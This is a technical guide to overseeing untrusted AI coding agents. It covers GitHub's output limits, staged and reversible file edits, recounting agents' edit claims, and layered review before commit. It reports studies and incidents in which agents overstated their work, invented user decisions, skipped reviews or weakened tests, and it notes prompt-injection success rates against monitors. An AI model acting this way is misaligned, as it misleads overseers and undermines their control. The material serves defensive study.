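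The drawback is that a single excess request throws away useful work. An attacker who can inject an instruction could block a whole night's fixes by making the agent ask for too many. This risk is usually acceptable with an untrusted model, because a lost run is easy to notice and repeat.

The limit applies separately to each type of request and each run. By default, a run may open only one pull request. An agent with a limit of three pull requests and three issues can create six items in one run, and ten simultaneous runs could open 30 pull requests. GitHub chose not to coordinate runs, to keep the system simple, so a team worried about too many pull requests also needs to limit how often the workflow runs.

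### Protecting the limits themselves

None of this helps if somebody can change the limit from three to unlimited before the workflow runs. GitHub guards against this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that almost certainly changes if the data changes even slightly. GitHub's *Workflow Structure* shows that the compiler puts a hash of the workflow's settings in the header of the compiled file. The system checks the hash before the workflow runs and stops if it doesn't match.

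GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026) lists detecting changes and catching out-of-date compiled files among the hash's purposes. The hash can do both because it shows whether two files match, but it doesn't show who wrote them. Anyone who can edit the settings and recompile the workflow will therefore produce a matching hash. GitHub acknowledges that an attacker who controls the repository can change any workflow, and recommends protected branches, code review and signed commits.

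The agent's lack of write permission is therefore the main thing stopping it from changing its own limits. It could still propose a change to the workflow file in a pull request, which a reviewer should treat as a request for more power.

The hash doesn't cover the agent's instructions. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* explains that the instructions load when the workflow runs, so a team can revise them without recompiling. Someone who can edit only the instructions could give the agent a completely different task, but the same limits would still apply.

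### What a count leaves open

A limit of three pull requests does little to restrict what is in them. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, each one may change up to 100 files by default, so three could change 300. Separate checks limit the size of changes and protect certain files.

Size is also a poor measure of harm. Renaming a function can alter 90 files without changing what the program does, and a one-line edit can turn off a password check. The processor's text cleaning can remove links to unapproved sites from titles, descriptions and comments, and stop the text from notifying people or triggering commands, but it doesn't check whether the proposed code is correct. GitHub accepts that an agent working within its limits may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content".

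A pull request is a staged change because the code doesn't reach the main branch until someone merges it. GitHub opens an agent's pull requests as drafts by default. A team can also let the agent request a merge, subject to conditions such as completed reviews, but that removes a useful pause before the merge.

According to GitHub, these pull requests don't start the repository's automated tests by default either. This keeps the agent's code off build servers until somebody decides to run it there, but it also means that a reviewer may see no failed tests only because the tests haven't run.

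### The version reviewed and the version committed

A check covers only the version of a change that it examined, so that same version must be the one committed. Suppose a programmer reads a diff in the agent's workspace, approves it and makes the commit a minute later. If a process the agent started is still running, it could rewrite a file during that minute, and the commit would contain code nobody had read. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

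*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two mainly about this gap. Both concern an agent that checks a file or web page, then acts on what it saw even though the original has since changed. One of them, *Mind the Gap*, combined rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls, and reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%.

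Rashidi suggests checking again immediately before use. GitHub's October specification includes this check for a request's target, such as the issue it will modify, and the request stops if the target isn't the authorised one. A second check shortens the gap between checking and use but doesn't close it if the agent can still make changes afterwards. Freezing the version before the review starts is safer.

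GitHub does this for requests by waiting until the agent has exited before it processes the artifact. Unchecked changes can still get in once a pull request exists, because a team can allow agents to push further changes to it. If a reviewer's approval applies to the whole pull request, it may cover code pushed after the review.

One defence is a frozen snapshot, a copy that the agent can no longer change. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that stores files in layers. To take a snapshot, it makes the current layer read-only and puts a new writable layer on top. Programs that already had files open could still write to the frozen layer, so DeltaBox detects these files and sends the next write to the new layer. The sandbox was designed to let agents try several approaches quickly, but the same technique would let a reviewer read a fixed version while the agent continued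 working.

The other defence is a content hash. The trusted side hashes the version under review, hashes it again at commit, and refuses the change if the two hashes differ. Git already provides most of this, because a commit's identifier is a hash that covers its files and history. A reviewer can approve that identifier instead of a branch name, which can later point to different code.

The main branch may have changed since the review, so merging an approved commit can create a combination that nobody has tested. The trusted side should run its checks again on the merged result.

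A hash reveals that something has changed but can't restore the approved version, so it works well with a snapshot, which preserves that version.

### Staging in the file system

GitHub's queue holds back changes to GitHub, but an agent on a programmer's own computer usually edits files directly. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose staging those edits in the file system. They first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The harm was inside the project folder in 58% of the cases where its location was known. An ordinary sandbox has to leave much of that folder writable. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users could not fully recover what they had lost. People chose which incidents to report, so these figures don't show how often such harm occurs in normal use.

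The researchers then built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When a program first opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the contents to a separate store and makes the changes there. It records a deletion as a marker that hides the original, and a rename as a pointer to the original. Programs run by the agent read the updated files, while the originals stay as they were. The user can inspect a diff of all the changes, then commit or discard them.

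YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of which files the command changed. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot without erasing the record of what happened in between, so the user can still see what the agent tried and abandoned.

The diff covers changes by any program to any file under YoloFS, so it would show a new Git hook, which an ordinary Git diff leaves out. As with a separate working copy, the programmer's editor cannot access staged files until the user commits them.

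Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 11 tasks, they asked the agent to run a routine command, such as a build or a code-style check, that also deleted or overwrote files without warning. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. Codex asked to run all 11 commands outside its sandbox, but gave the user no indication of what they would destroy.

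With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three because they seemed to fit the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS, matching the baseline. In the first published version of these results, users had to respond 0.4 times per task on average with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

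The projects in the 11 damage tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing source file was easy to notice. A real build may create thousands of files, and one harmful change could go unnoticed. The agent was also trying to help, and the damage came from the commands. A hostile agent would have no reason to reverse damage it had caused on purpose, so the eight successes don't apply to that case.

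YoloFS kept the changes out of the original files in all 11 tasks, which is the more relevant result for an untrusted model. Keeping them out protects the user only if the agent can't issue the commit command and someone reads the diff carefully. The user should also stop the agent before the review, because anything the agent wrote after the diff appeared would be added to the staged changes.

Staging added little time. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

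### Rolling back a bad step

Rashidi's survey also covers two systems built mainly to return a sandbox to an earlier state. DeltaBox restores running programs as well as files. Restoring only the files can cause errors, because a program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. The other system, from Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), treats each command like a database transaction. It copies the project folder, runs the command and restores the copy if the command fails.

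| System | What it restores | What triggers a rollback | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Files | The agent or the user | Little effect on ordinary file operations |
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs | A search program returning to an earlier attempt | 10.83 ms to save, 1.86 ms to restore |
| Yan's sandbox | The project folder | A command that reports failure | 1.82 seconds on a 250 MB project |

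DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed, and does so while the model generates its next response. Dong and colleagues tested it on agents that fixed software bugs by trying many alternatives and often backtracking. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with existing methods, but 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. These figures don't measure how well it would resist an attack.

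Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the measured time to install a package rose from 4.69 seconds without the sandbox to 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%.

A more serious problem with an untrusted model is that Yan's sandbox treats any command that finishes normally as a success and discards the backup, even if the command deleted the wrong folder. An agent could also write a script that reports success whatever it has done. The sandbox tries to block destructive commands with a denylist, but Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Commands on Yan's safe list skip the backup, which relies on the same kind of trust in command names that failed in Codex.

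Yan's sandbox restored the project in all 20 attempts in which a command failed. The evaluation used only ten scenarios, all designed by Yan, and a very small model with about 26 million parameters. Rashidi criticises researchers across the field for testing defences against attacks they designed themselves, because those defences may not stop other people's attacks.

### What rollback can't undo

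No file system can take back information that has already left the computer, as Zhong and colleagues point out, so YoloFS applies its access rules before a program reads a file. The user can allow access to a path, make it read-only, block it or hide it. YoloFS prompts the user about any path without a rule.

Restoring files can't reverse a request to an outside service either. Yan suggests that a future system could follow the request with an action that cancels its effect, such as shutting down a cloud server the agent had started. This requires a complete record of the agent's actions and works only when the effect is reversible. Deleting Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from the registry, for example, would not have removed it from the systems that had already installed it.

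A rollback may also leave the cause of the damage in place. YoloFS restores files but leaves the model's prompt unchanged, which is useful when an honest agent needs to learn from a mistake. But if an injected instruction caused the damage, that instruction is still in the prompt and the model may follow it again. The trusted side would then need to restart the agent with a clean prompt as well as restore the files.

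Actions that can't be undone therefore have to wait for approval. GitHub's queue already does this for issues, comments and pull requests. An agent that needs to send an email or publish a package could likewise record a request, which a program on the trusted side would carry out only after a check.

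## Edit counts and other claims the agent makes about its work

Before approving a change, a person on the trusted side usually reads the agent's own account of it. That account often includes an edit count, a figure for how much the agent changed, such as "12 call sites updated in 5 files". The model may have written this figure without counting anything. The trusted side can recount the edits if it has the starting commit and the final files.

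### What an edit count can mean

"Edits" can refer to at least four quantities, and each can differ from the others without anyone making a mistake.

| Count | One unit | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tool calls | A request to edit for which the tool returned no error | One call can change many places, or undo an earlier call |
| Replacements | One occurrence of the old text exchanged for the new | A plain text search also finds comments |
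| Files changed | A file that differs between two versions | A renamed file can count as one file or two |
| Lines added and deleted | A line that appears in only one of the two versions | A modified line counts twice |

Git's documentation describes one option that prints the number of lines added to and deleted from each file, and another that prints totals for the whole change along with the number of files. Neither option counts modified lines separately, so if an agent changes one word in a line, Git counts one line deleted and one added.

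In *git diff*, a message to Git's mailing list, Lamb (2011) asked for a way to report modified lines. The message gave an example in which Git counted three lines added and two deleted. From those totals alone, a reader can't tell whether two lines were modified and one was added, or whether there were five unrelated changes.

Two people can also get different counts from the same pair of versions. Git offers several algorithms for matching lines, and the default doesn't always find the smallest diff, so switching algorithms can change the totals. Git can also count or ignore changes in spacing. With rename detection on, it treats a file as renamed if at least half of its content is the same, and counts only the lines that differ. With detection off, renaming a 200-line file produces 200 deletions and 200 additions. Binary files, such as images, get a dash instead of a number.

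In *Counts empty lines as lines deleted*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported an inflated number of deletions, and a reply suggested line endings as the cause. Windows and Unix mark the end of a line with different hidden characters. If an agent converts a file from one kind to the other, it changes every line without altering the visible text.

The trusted side should therefore choose a definition before the work starts and run the count with the same options every time.

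### A recount from the files

In an invented example, a worker (a coding agent with one bounded task) must replace every call to an old function with a call to a new one. It reports "12 call sites updated in 5 files", where a call site is a place in the code that calls a function.

The trusted side noted the identifier of the starting commit before the worker began. Once the worker has stopped, the trusted side freezes the final files and counts the calls to both functions in each version:

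| File | Old calls at the start | Old calls at the end | New calls at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| orders.py | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| billing.py | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| profile.py | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| search.py | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| export.py | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **4** | **8** |

The number of old calls fell by eight, from 12 to 4, and the number of new calls rose by eight. The two changes match in every file, so the worker appears to have replaced eight calls in four files. It did not edit export.py. The drop in old calls would not be enough on its own to show replacement, because the worker could have deleted some calls without replacing them.

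The task is complete only when no old calls remain, and here four remain. The trusted side should search the whole final repository for them, including files that didn't exist at the start, because the worker may have added an old call somewhere new.

The search should use a tool that parses the programming language, since a plain text search would also count comments that mention the old function. Git has an option that finds files in which the number of occurrences of a string has changed. It would quickly list the four edited files here, but it would miss a file in which the worker removed one call to the old function and added another.

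Suppose the two calls in billing.py are on the same line. Git would then report seven lines added and seven deleted. A worker that claimed 14 changed lines would be right by Git's count, and one that claimed four edits could also be right if it had run one search-and-replace per file. These numbers differ from eight only because they are counts of different things, and anyone who knows the unit can reconcile them with the files.

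The claim "12 call sites updated" can't be reconciled in this way, because four of those sites still call the old function, and an updated site, in any ordinary sense, would not. The worker may have found 12 calls in five files and reported that count as the number it updated. That would make the error careless instead of deceptive, but the claim would still be false. The trusted side can reject the change and send back the locations of the four remaining calls without deciding which it was.

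### Keeping the agent's numbers out of the decision

An inflated count does harm when a team uses it to decide whether to accept or review a change. Suppose a team knows that there are 12 old calls and automatically accepts the work when the worker reports 12 updates. It would accept the example above, and the four remaining calls would fail if the team then deleted the old function. A team might also send a change to a human reviewer only when the worker reports leaving something unfinished. The inflated count would then prevent the review most likely to find the problem.

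The defence is to bar acceptance rules from using any number the agent supplies, even indirectly through a commit message, a progress file or the output of a script the agent could edit. GitHub's processor, for example, counts an agent's requests itself before applying a limit.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) extends the idea to other claims of completion. Its check compares the starting and ending versions, inspects the diff and runs the relevant tests from the recorded workspace. It also recommends taking evidence from the system that holds whatever the claim is about. For example, if an agent claims to have changed a database's structure, a checker should inspect the actual structure and run a test on an isolated copy of the database, as well as read the file that was supposed to make the change.

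The reviewer can still get the agent's number alongside the recount. If the two differ, the reviewer has reason to read the rest of the message more sceptically, but even if they match, the change should still go through every other check.

There appears to be no published case in which an inflated edit count alone defeated a sandbox, which isn't surprising because a sandbox doesn't use the agent's count. The danger is that an inflated count could mislead someone deciding later whether to accept the work. The case for recounting the edits therefore rests mostly on how little effort it takes and on broader evidence that agents misreport what they have done.

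### How often agents misreport their work

The closest published evidence on wrong counts comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They collected cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent conceded. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 11 (3.2%) involved a wrong quantity. One agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the developer asked how, the agent recounted, got 10, and also had to correct the project's status file.

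Another agent reported "7 locations updated", but at one of the seven it had added only supporting code, not the tooltip it claimed. Yang and colleagues classified this as a misreported action, so the figure of 11 probably leaves out some inflated counts.

Overstated success was much more common, at 69.3% of the claims. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The work was real, but the agent had pushed it to a different repository from the one the pull request used, so the pull request hadn't changed.

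These proportions can't show how common misreporting is, because they cover only claims that a developer noticed and an agent then admitted. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each report in a separate sample of 435 work reports with the record of its session, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond what the records established, even if nothing showed it to be false, so the 37% includes overconfident reports as well as false ones.

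Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used a much stricter standard. It studied 8,600 sessions from its own internal use and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real sessions by open-source developers, and measured overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the agent's own evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a review or other check without the user's permission. Transluce classed a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into production. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

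Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric for each behaviour. The researchers had revised these rubrics after trying them on 100 random sessions and checking the severe cases by hand. They had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe finding and then decide whether it should stand, and they reviewed the disagreements. This procedure catches false alarms better than missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

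In one of the severe cases, a broken planning tool that was supposed to put questions to the user returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent wrote as if the user had made a specific choice. It then committed a file of these invented decisions, which other agents would have treated as settled, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from one developer's sessions, possibly because that developer's instructions contained unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the evasion rate among sessions with a review must be higher than 1.9%. The judge saw only transcripts, not the full code, and had difficulty detecting what an agent had left out. Developers used different models for different tasks, so the results can't show which model is the most honest.

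The 37% and 1.8% figures differ largely because Yang and colleagues counted reports with any unsupported claim, while Transluce counted sessions with a severe one. The two studies are not independent, because both draw on SWE-chat. The developers in that collection chose to publish their logs, so the results may not carry over to private company code.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including SWE-chat's, for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. They found 16,118, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. This method misses false reports that developers believed, because they had no reason to push back.

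When agents misreport their work, they seem mostly to overstate it. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. A claim of success therefore needs checking, but it is reasonable to stop work when an agent reports failure, since a false report of failure mostly wastes time.

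Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the session's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same underlying model with a one-line prompt found 60%. A detector like this could point a reviewer to doubtful claims, but it needs records that the agent can't alter, and it misses too many unfaithful claims to be the only check. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

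### Tests that pass and tests that never ran

An agent's report that "all tests pass" can be true but misleading. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent's repair to Django, a Python web framework. Part of the program ignored requests to flush its output (send any waiting text immediately). The agent made the program flush after every write, but explicit requests still had no effect. The official test passed because it checked only whether a flush had occurred at some point. The change also broke another kind of output.

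In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit stopped the test program from starting properly, so neither of the two requested test suites ran any tests. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. Gao tested two fairly small models on 31 tasks, which is enough to show how these errors arise but not how often larger models make them.

A reviewer therefore needs to know what a test checks before relying on a passing result. The trusted side should run the tests itself on the final version and record how many ran. This would have exposed the second case, but not the first.

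### Descriptions of pull requests

A pull request's description is another report on the agent's work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 406 of them (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

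Of 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, and another 22.0% left out significant changes. For an untrusted model, omissions are at least as worrying as invented changes, because a reviewer who trusts the description won't look for something it doesn't mention.

The 1.7% figure comes from a rough score that compares a description's length with the amount of code changed and checks whether the kinds of file and task the description mentions fit the change. When people labelled 600 of the pull requests by hand, the score had caught only 55% of the clearly misaligned ones, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. It also can't check specific statements, so it could easily miss a description that claimed 12 updated call sites when the agent had updated only eight.

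Some of the mismatches may be unfinished drafts instead of misleading accounts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for standard phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Developers accepted 3.4% of Copilot's badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 59.4% of its other pull requests. Across all five agents, the figures were 28.3% and 80.0%. Developers may have accepted fewer of the mismatched pull requests because they noticed the mismatches, or because the code was also worse.

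Agents may describe their changes at least as accurately as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Businge, 2026) compared merged pull requests from agents and humans and found that the agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs. But a description can be similar to a diff and still be false, and the sample excludes pull requests that reviewers rejected, which include most of the worst mismatches in the other study.

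### When the tools are wrong

Sometimes an agent accurately reports what its tools returned, but the tools are wrong. Explyt, a company that makes a coding agent, collected public bug reports of this kind. In one, GitHub Copilot called a testing tool with a test name that matched nothing. The tool ran no tests but returned the same success code as for a pass, so Copilot told the user that all the tests had passed. The tool's maintainers diagnosed and fixed the fault. A harness could similarly record success for an action that the sandbox had blocked, so it needs to check the outcome and not just whether the call returned.

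Editing tools can also misreport whether an edit succeeded. A user of Mindstone's Rebel reported in *Edit Tool Silent Failures When File Open in Rebel Editor* that some edits returned "success" without changing the file. In *Edit_file lies about status*, a Cursor user described the opposite fault, where the tool wrote the change but reported a failure. The agent would then retry the edit on a file that already contained it. In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, a user of Google's tools found one case where the tool returned success but had damaged the file. A count of successful tool calls can therefore be too high or too low, even when the harness keeps the count and the model can't influence it.

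The displays people use to review changes can also be wrong. According to *Chat code diff reports a false code deletion*, Cursor's chat window showed deleted lines when Git's diff contained only two added ones. This is confusing, but the fault in *List of changed files is missing entries* is more serious because Cursor listed only two of the three files the agent had changed. The edits to the third file were on the disk, but a reviewer working from the list would never have opened it. Cursor's staff confirmed that this was a known bug. It can occur when an agent edits files containing earlier changes that the user has committed but not marked as reviewed.

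In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported a more complete failure. The tool displayed changes to seven files, each with a count of lines added and deleted, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that the work was complete and showed the output of passing tests. The user searched the computer and found neither of the two new files, one of which was supposed to contain 120 lines of tests. There was also no commit that matched the work.

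When the user asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had invented the test output and confused proposed changes with saved ones. This is plausible, but it came from the same model whose reports had just proved false, and it can't establish whether the fault was in the model, the display or the code that saves files. The search of the disk is much better evidence, and it didn't depend on knowing the cause.

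Explyt's collection includes similar reports about other products. A Claude Code user found that the agent had printed commands for committing and pushing its work without running them. A Codex reviewer cited commits that didn't exist in any copy of the repository. In another case, Codex listed files as uncommitted when it had just committed them. Most of these are individual accounts, and Explyt has a product to sell, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Explyt recommends checking the repository for a commit, the disk for a file and the test program's own output for a test result, and says each check takes less than a minute.

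### A correct count and 196 missing links

Even a correct count from the trusted side can fail to measure what the reviewer needs to know. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that collected the bookmarks from a folder of personal notes into one table, then deleted 474 of the note files. The owner found the agent's report convincing but checked it anyway. They found no discrepancies when they counted the deletions in the commit, opened four of the files the agent had kept, and compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes.

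Later that night, a separately written program extracted the links again and found 196 more. The agent's conversion had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes had more than one. The corrected table had 919 rows, so more than a fifth of the links had been missing. The deleted notes were still in Git's history, so the owner could recover them.

The deletion count showed how many files had been deleted, but not whether their contents had survived. Sampling the table couldn't reveal the missing links either, because a missing link has no row to sample, and the sampled rows came from notes with a single link, which the conversion handled correctly. The author concludes that a completeness check has to start from the source, by listing every link in the original notes and looking for each one in the result. The recount of call sites works the same way when it starts from the 12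 old calls in the starting commit.

The author later published a small exercise with five fictional notes and several deliberately wrong conversions. One conversion has the right number of rows, distinct links and retained notes, but contains a wrong link. Comparing each note with its own links catches this error, which a check of the totals alone would miss.

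## Adversarial review before commit

Adversarial review checks a change for harm and false claims before the trusted side commits it. This review is needed because a change can replace every old function call and still do harm that recounting the calls would not reveal.

The worker that claimed to have updated 12 call sites had left four unchanged. The trusted side sent back the four locations, and the worker submitted a second version. The trusted side recounted and found that all 12 calls had changed. But the diff also adds a package to the project's dependencies and edits a test of the billing code, and the worker mentioned neither change in its message.

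### What the reviewer receives and where the verdict goes

The reviewer needs the task as the user wrote it, a diff that the trusted side computed from frozen copies of both versions, and the original logs. The reviewer judges the edits against the task, which in this example does not call for a new package.

GitHub collects logs from its firewall, proxy and gateway. It also records sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables, with logging that runs inside the agent's container. A hostile agent has a better chance of interfering with these records, so a reviewer should give them less weight than the other logs.

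These inputs deliberately exclude the worker's closing message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model checking Claude's actions isn't given Claude's messages, because Claude could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It isn't given the results of tool calls either, since those may contain injected instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the checker got worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. A commit reviewer can likewise judge the diff first, then compare it with the worker's message in a separate pass. In the example, that second pass would reveal the two unmentioned edits.

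The review's verdict is pass, reject or refer to a person. It includes the reasons and the identifier of the version reviewed. The verdict goes directly to the commit step, a program on the trusted side that commits a version only after receiving a pass for that version's identifier.

If the worker carried the verdict to the commit step, it could change a rejection to a pass or reuse the pass from an earlier version. If it only reported the verdict, the commit step would be relying on an untrusted model's statement. In the sessions Transluce studied, one agent invented 16 answers from its user, so a worker could plausibly invent an approval. Anthropic similarly warns that designers of multi-agent systems may mistakenly trust a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because the output came from their own system.

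A review verdict should have at least as much protection as GitHub gives to agents' requests. GitHub says those requests may reach the write job only through artifact storage, which keeps an audit log and makes tampering evident, and never through environment variables, network connections or shared folders.

### Fixed rules, then a model, then a person

Fixed rules should run first because they take little compute, return the same result for the same input, and aren't affected by persuasive text. They also filter out many bad changes before a model or a person has to read them.

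| Check | What a clean result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected paths | No listed file has changed | Harm in ordinary source files |
| Secrets | No text matches a known credential format | Credentials in an unfamiliar form |
| Dependencies | New packages exist, are old enough and have no known vulnerabilities | Whether the project needs them, and flaws nobody has reported |
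| Altered tests | No test has disappeared or lost assertions | Whether the tests check the right thing |
| Edit counts | The worker's numbers match a recount | Whether the edits are correct |
| Model reviewer | The model found no problem | Whatever the model missed |
| Person | Someone accountable accepted the change | Whatever that person missed or didn't read |

The protected paths should include files that other tools run or use as instructions. GitHub protects package lists, agent instruction files, the file that names required reviewers, and every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. The last rule also covers settings folders that don't exist yet. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about the default when a change touches one of these files. According to some passages, the request fails, but according to another, GitHub opens the pull request and asks for changes. A team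 should set the policy explicitly.

Dependencies need their own rule because models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register those names. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, recommends blocking packages below a minimum age and treating anything less than 30 days old with suspicion. It also recommends automatically flagging any change in which an agent deletes a test or reduces the number of assertions (the statements a test checks). Agents sometimes do this to get a failing test suite to pass.

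Suppose the new package in the example is nine days old. The dependency rule rejects the change, and the worker submits a third version without the package. That version still contains the edited test, so the rule for altered tests flags the change for human review, and the model reviewer reads it in the meantime.

A check that crashes reports no problems, so a commit step that looks only for reported problems would treat the change as clean. The commit step should instead require a pass from every check on its list. GitHub applies the same principle to staged requests, rejecting them after an error instead of continuing with weaker protection. If the person never responds, the change stays staged. However, an outage in the model reviewer stops all commits, which may tempt a team under pressure to make the check optional.

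### GitHub's threat-detection job

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a model reviews the agent's output before it reaches the jobs with write permission. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this review runs automatically in any workflow that stages changes, unless the team turns it off. After the agent's job finishes, a separate job downloads the workflow's instructions, the agent's list of requests and its patch (the diff in a form Git can apply). A model with security-focused instructions then examines all three. This job has no write permission and no access to the agent's running environment.

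The model checks whether the output contains signs of prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch, such as one that adds a backdoor. It answers yes or no for each and gives its reasons, and the agent has no part in delivering the verdict. A single "yes" fails the workflow, so the jobs with write permission never start.

If the detection job fails, perhaps because of a network fault, the workflow also stops. After a warning, GitHub goes ahead with the request but requires a person to review the change before anyone merges it. For a pull request, it posts a review asking for changes, with the reason and a link to the logs. This is sensible for doubtful code, but it would be too late for a leaked password, because everyone who can read the repository can see the text once the pull request is open.

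The patch comes from the agent's job rather than from a comparison made on the trusted side. An inaccurate patch would misrepresent the agent's workspace, but it couldn't add unreviewed code to the repository, because the write job applies the same patch that the reviewer read.

A more serious limit is that the reviewer sees only those three files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code.

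Teams can choose a different model for the detection job or add conventional scanners that search code for secrets and risky patterns. They can also turn the model off and use only the scanners. GitHub's documentation gives no miss rate or false-block rate for the default setup, so a team that depends on it would have to measure both.

### Approving an action and reviewing a change

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature of the same name. When Codex is working in its sandbox and needs permission for an action the sandbox doesn't allow, such as contacting a blocked site or editing a file outside the workspace, a second Codex agent decides in place of the user. The feature doesn't change the sandbox's limits and, despite its name, doesn't review finished changes.

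The reviewing agent sees the user's messages, the worker's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the requested action, but not the worker's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. Because it reads the worker's messages, it has more context than Anthropic's checker but is more exposed to persuasion.

After a denial, Codex tells the worker not to seek the same result in another way. The worker must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the worker's turn. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the worker that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The user can allow one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer examines the retry too and may deny it again.

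*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks of three kinds.

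Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published less favourable results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access, and in 5.83% with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so the current rate may differ.

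Auto-review can't replace a check before commit, because an agent can write harmful code inside the workspace without asking to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this and add that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a scheming model, which might also make a harmful request look benign.

OpenAI has a separate code reviewer for finished changes. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* recommends it to teams that want another signal before a person approves a merge. The reviewer's findings are therefore advice for that person, whereas GitHub's detection job can stop a change by itself.

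OpenAI designed this reviewer to avoid false alarms, even at the cost of missing some bugs, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer's suspicion is 10% likely to be correct, and that checking it and suffering a false alarm are each a loss of one unit. If the suspected fault is an ordinary bug that would cause a loss of ten units, the expected value of reporting it is 0.1 × 10 − 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9, so the reviewer should stay silent. If it is a backdoor that would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected value is 98.1, so the reviewer should report it. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs may therefore withhold suspicions that matter when the author is an untrusted model. Teams can use their instructions to the reviewer to adjust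 how readily it reports suspicions.

### What a 17% miss rate means

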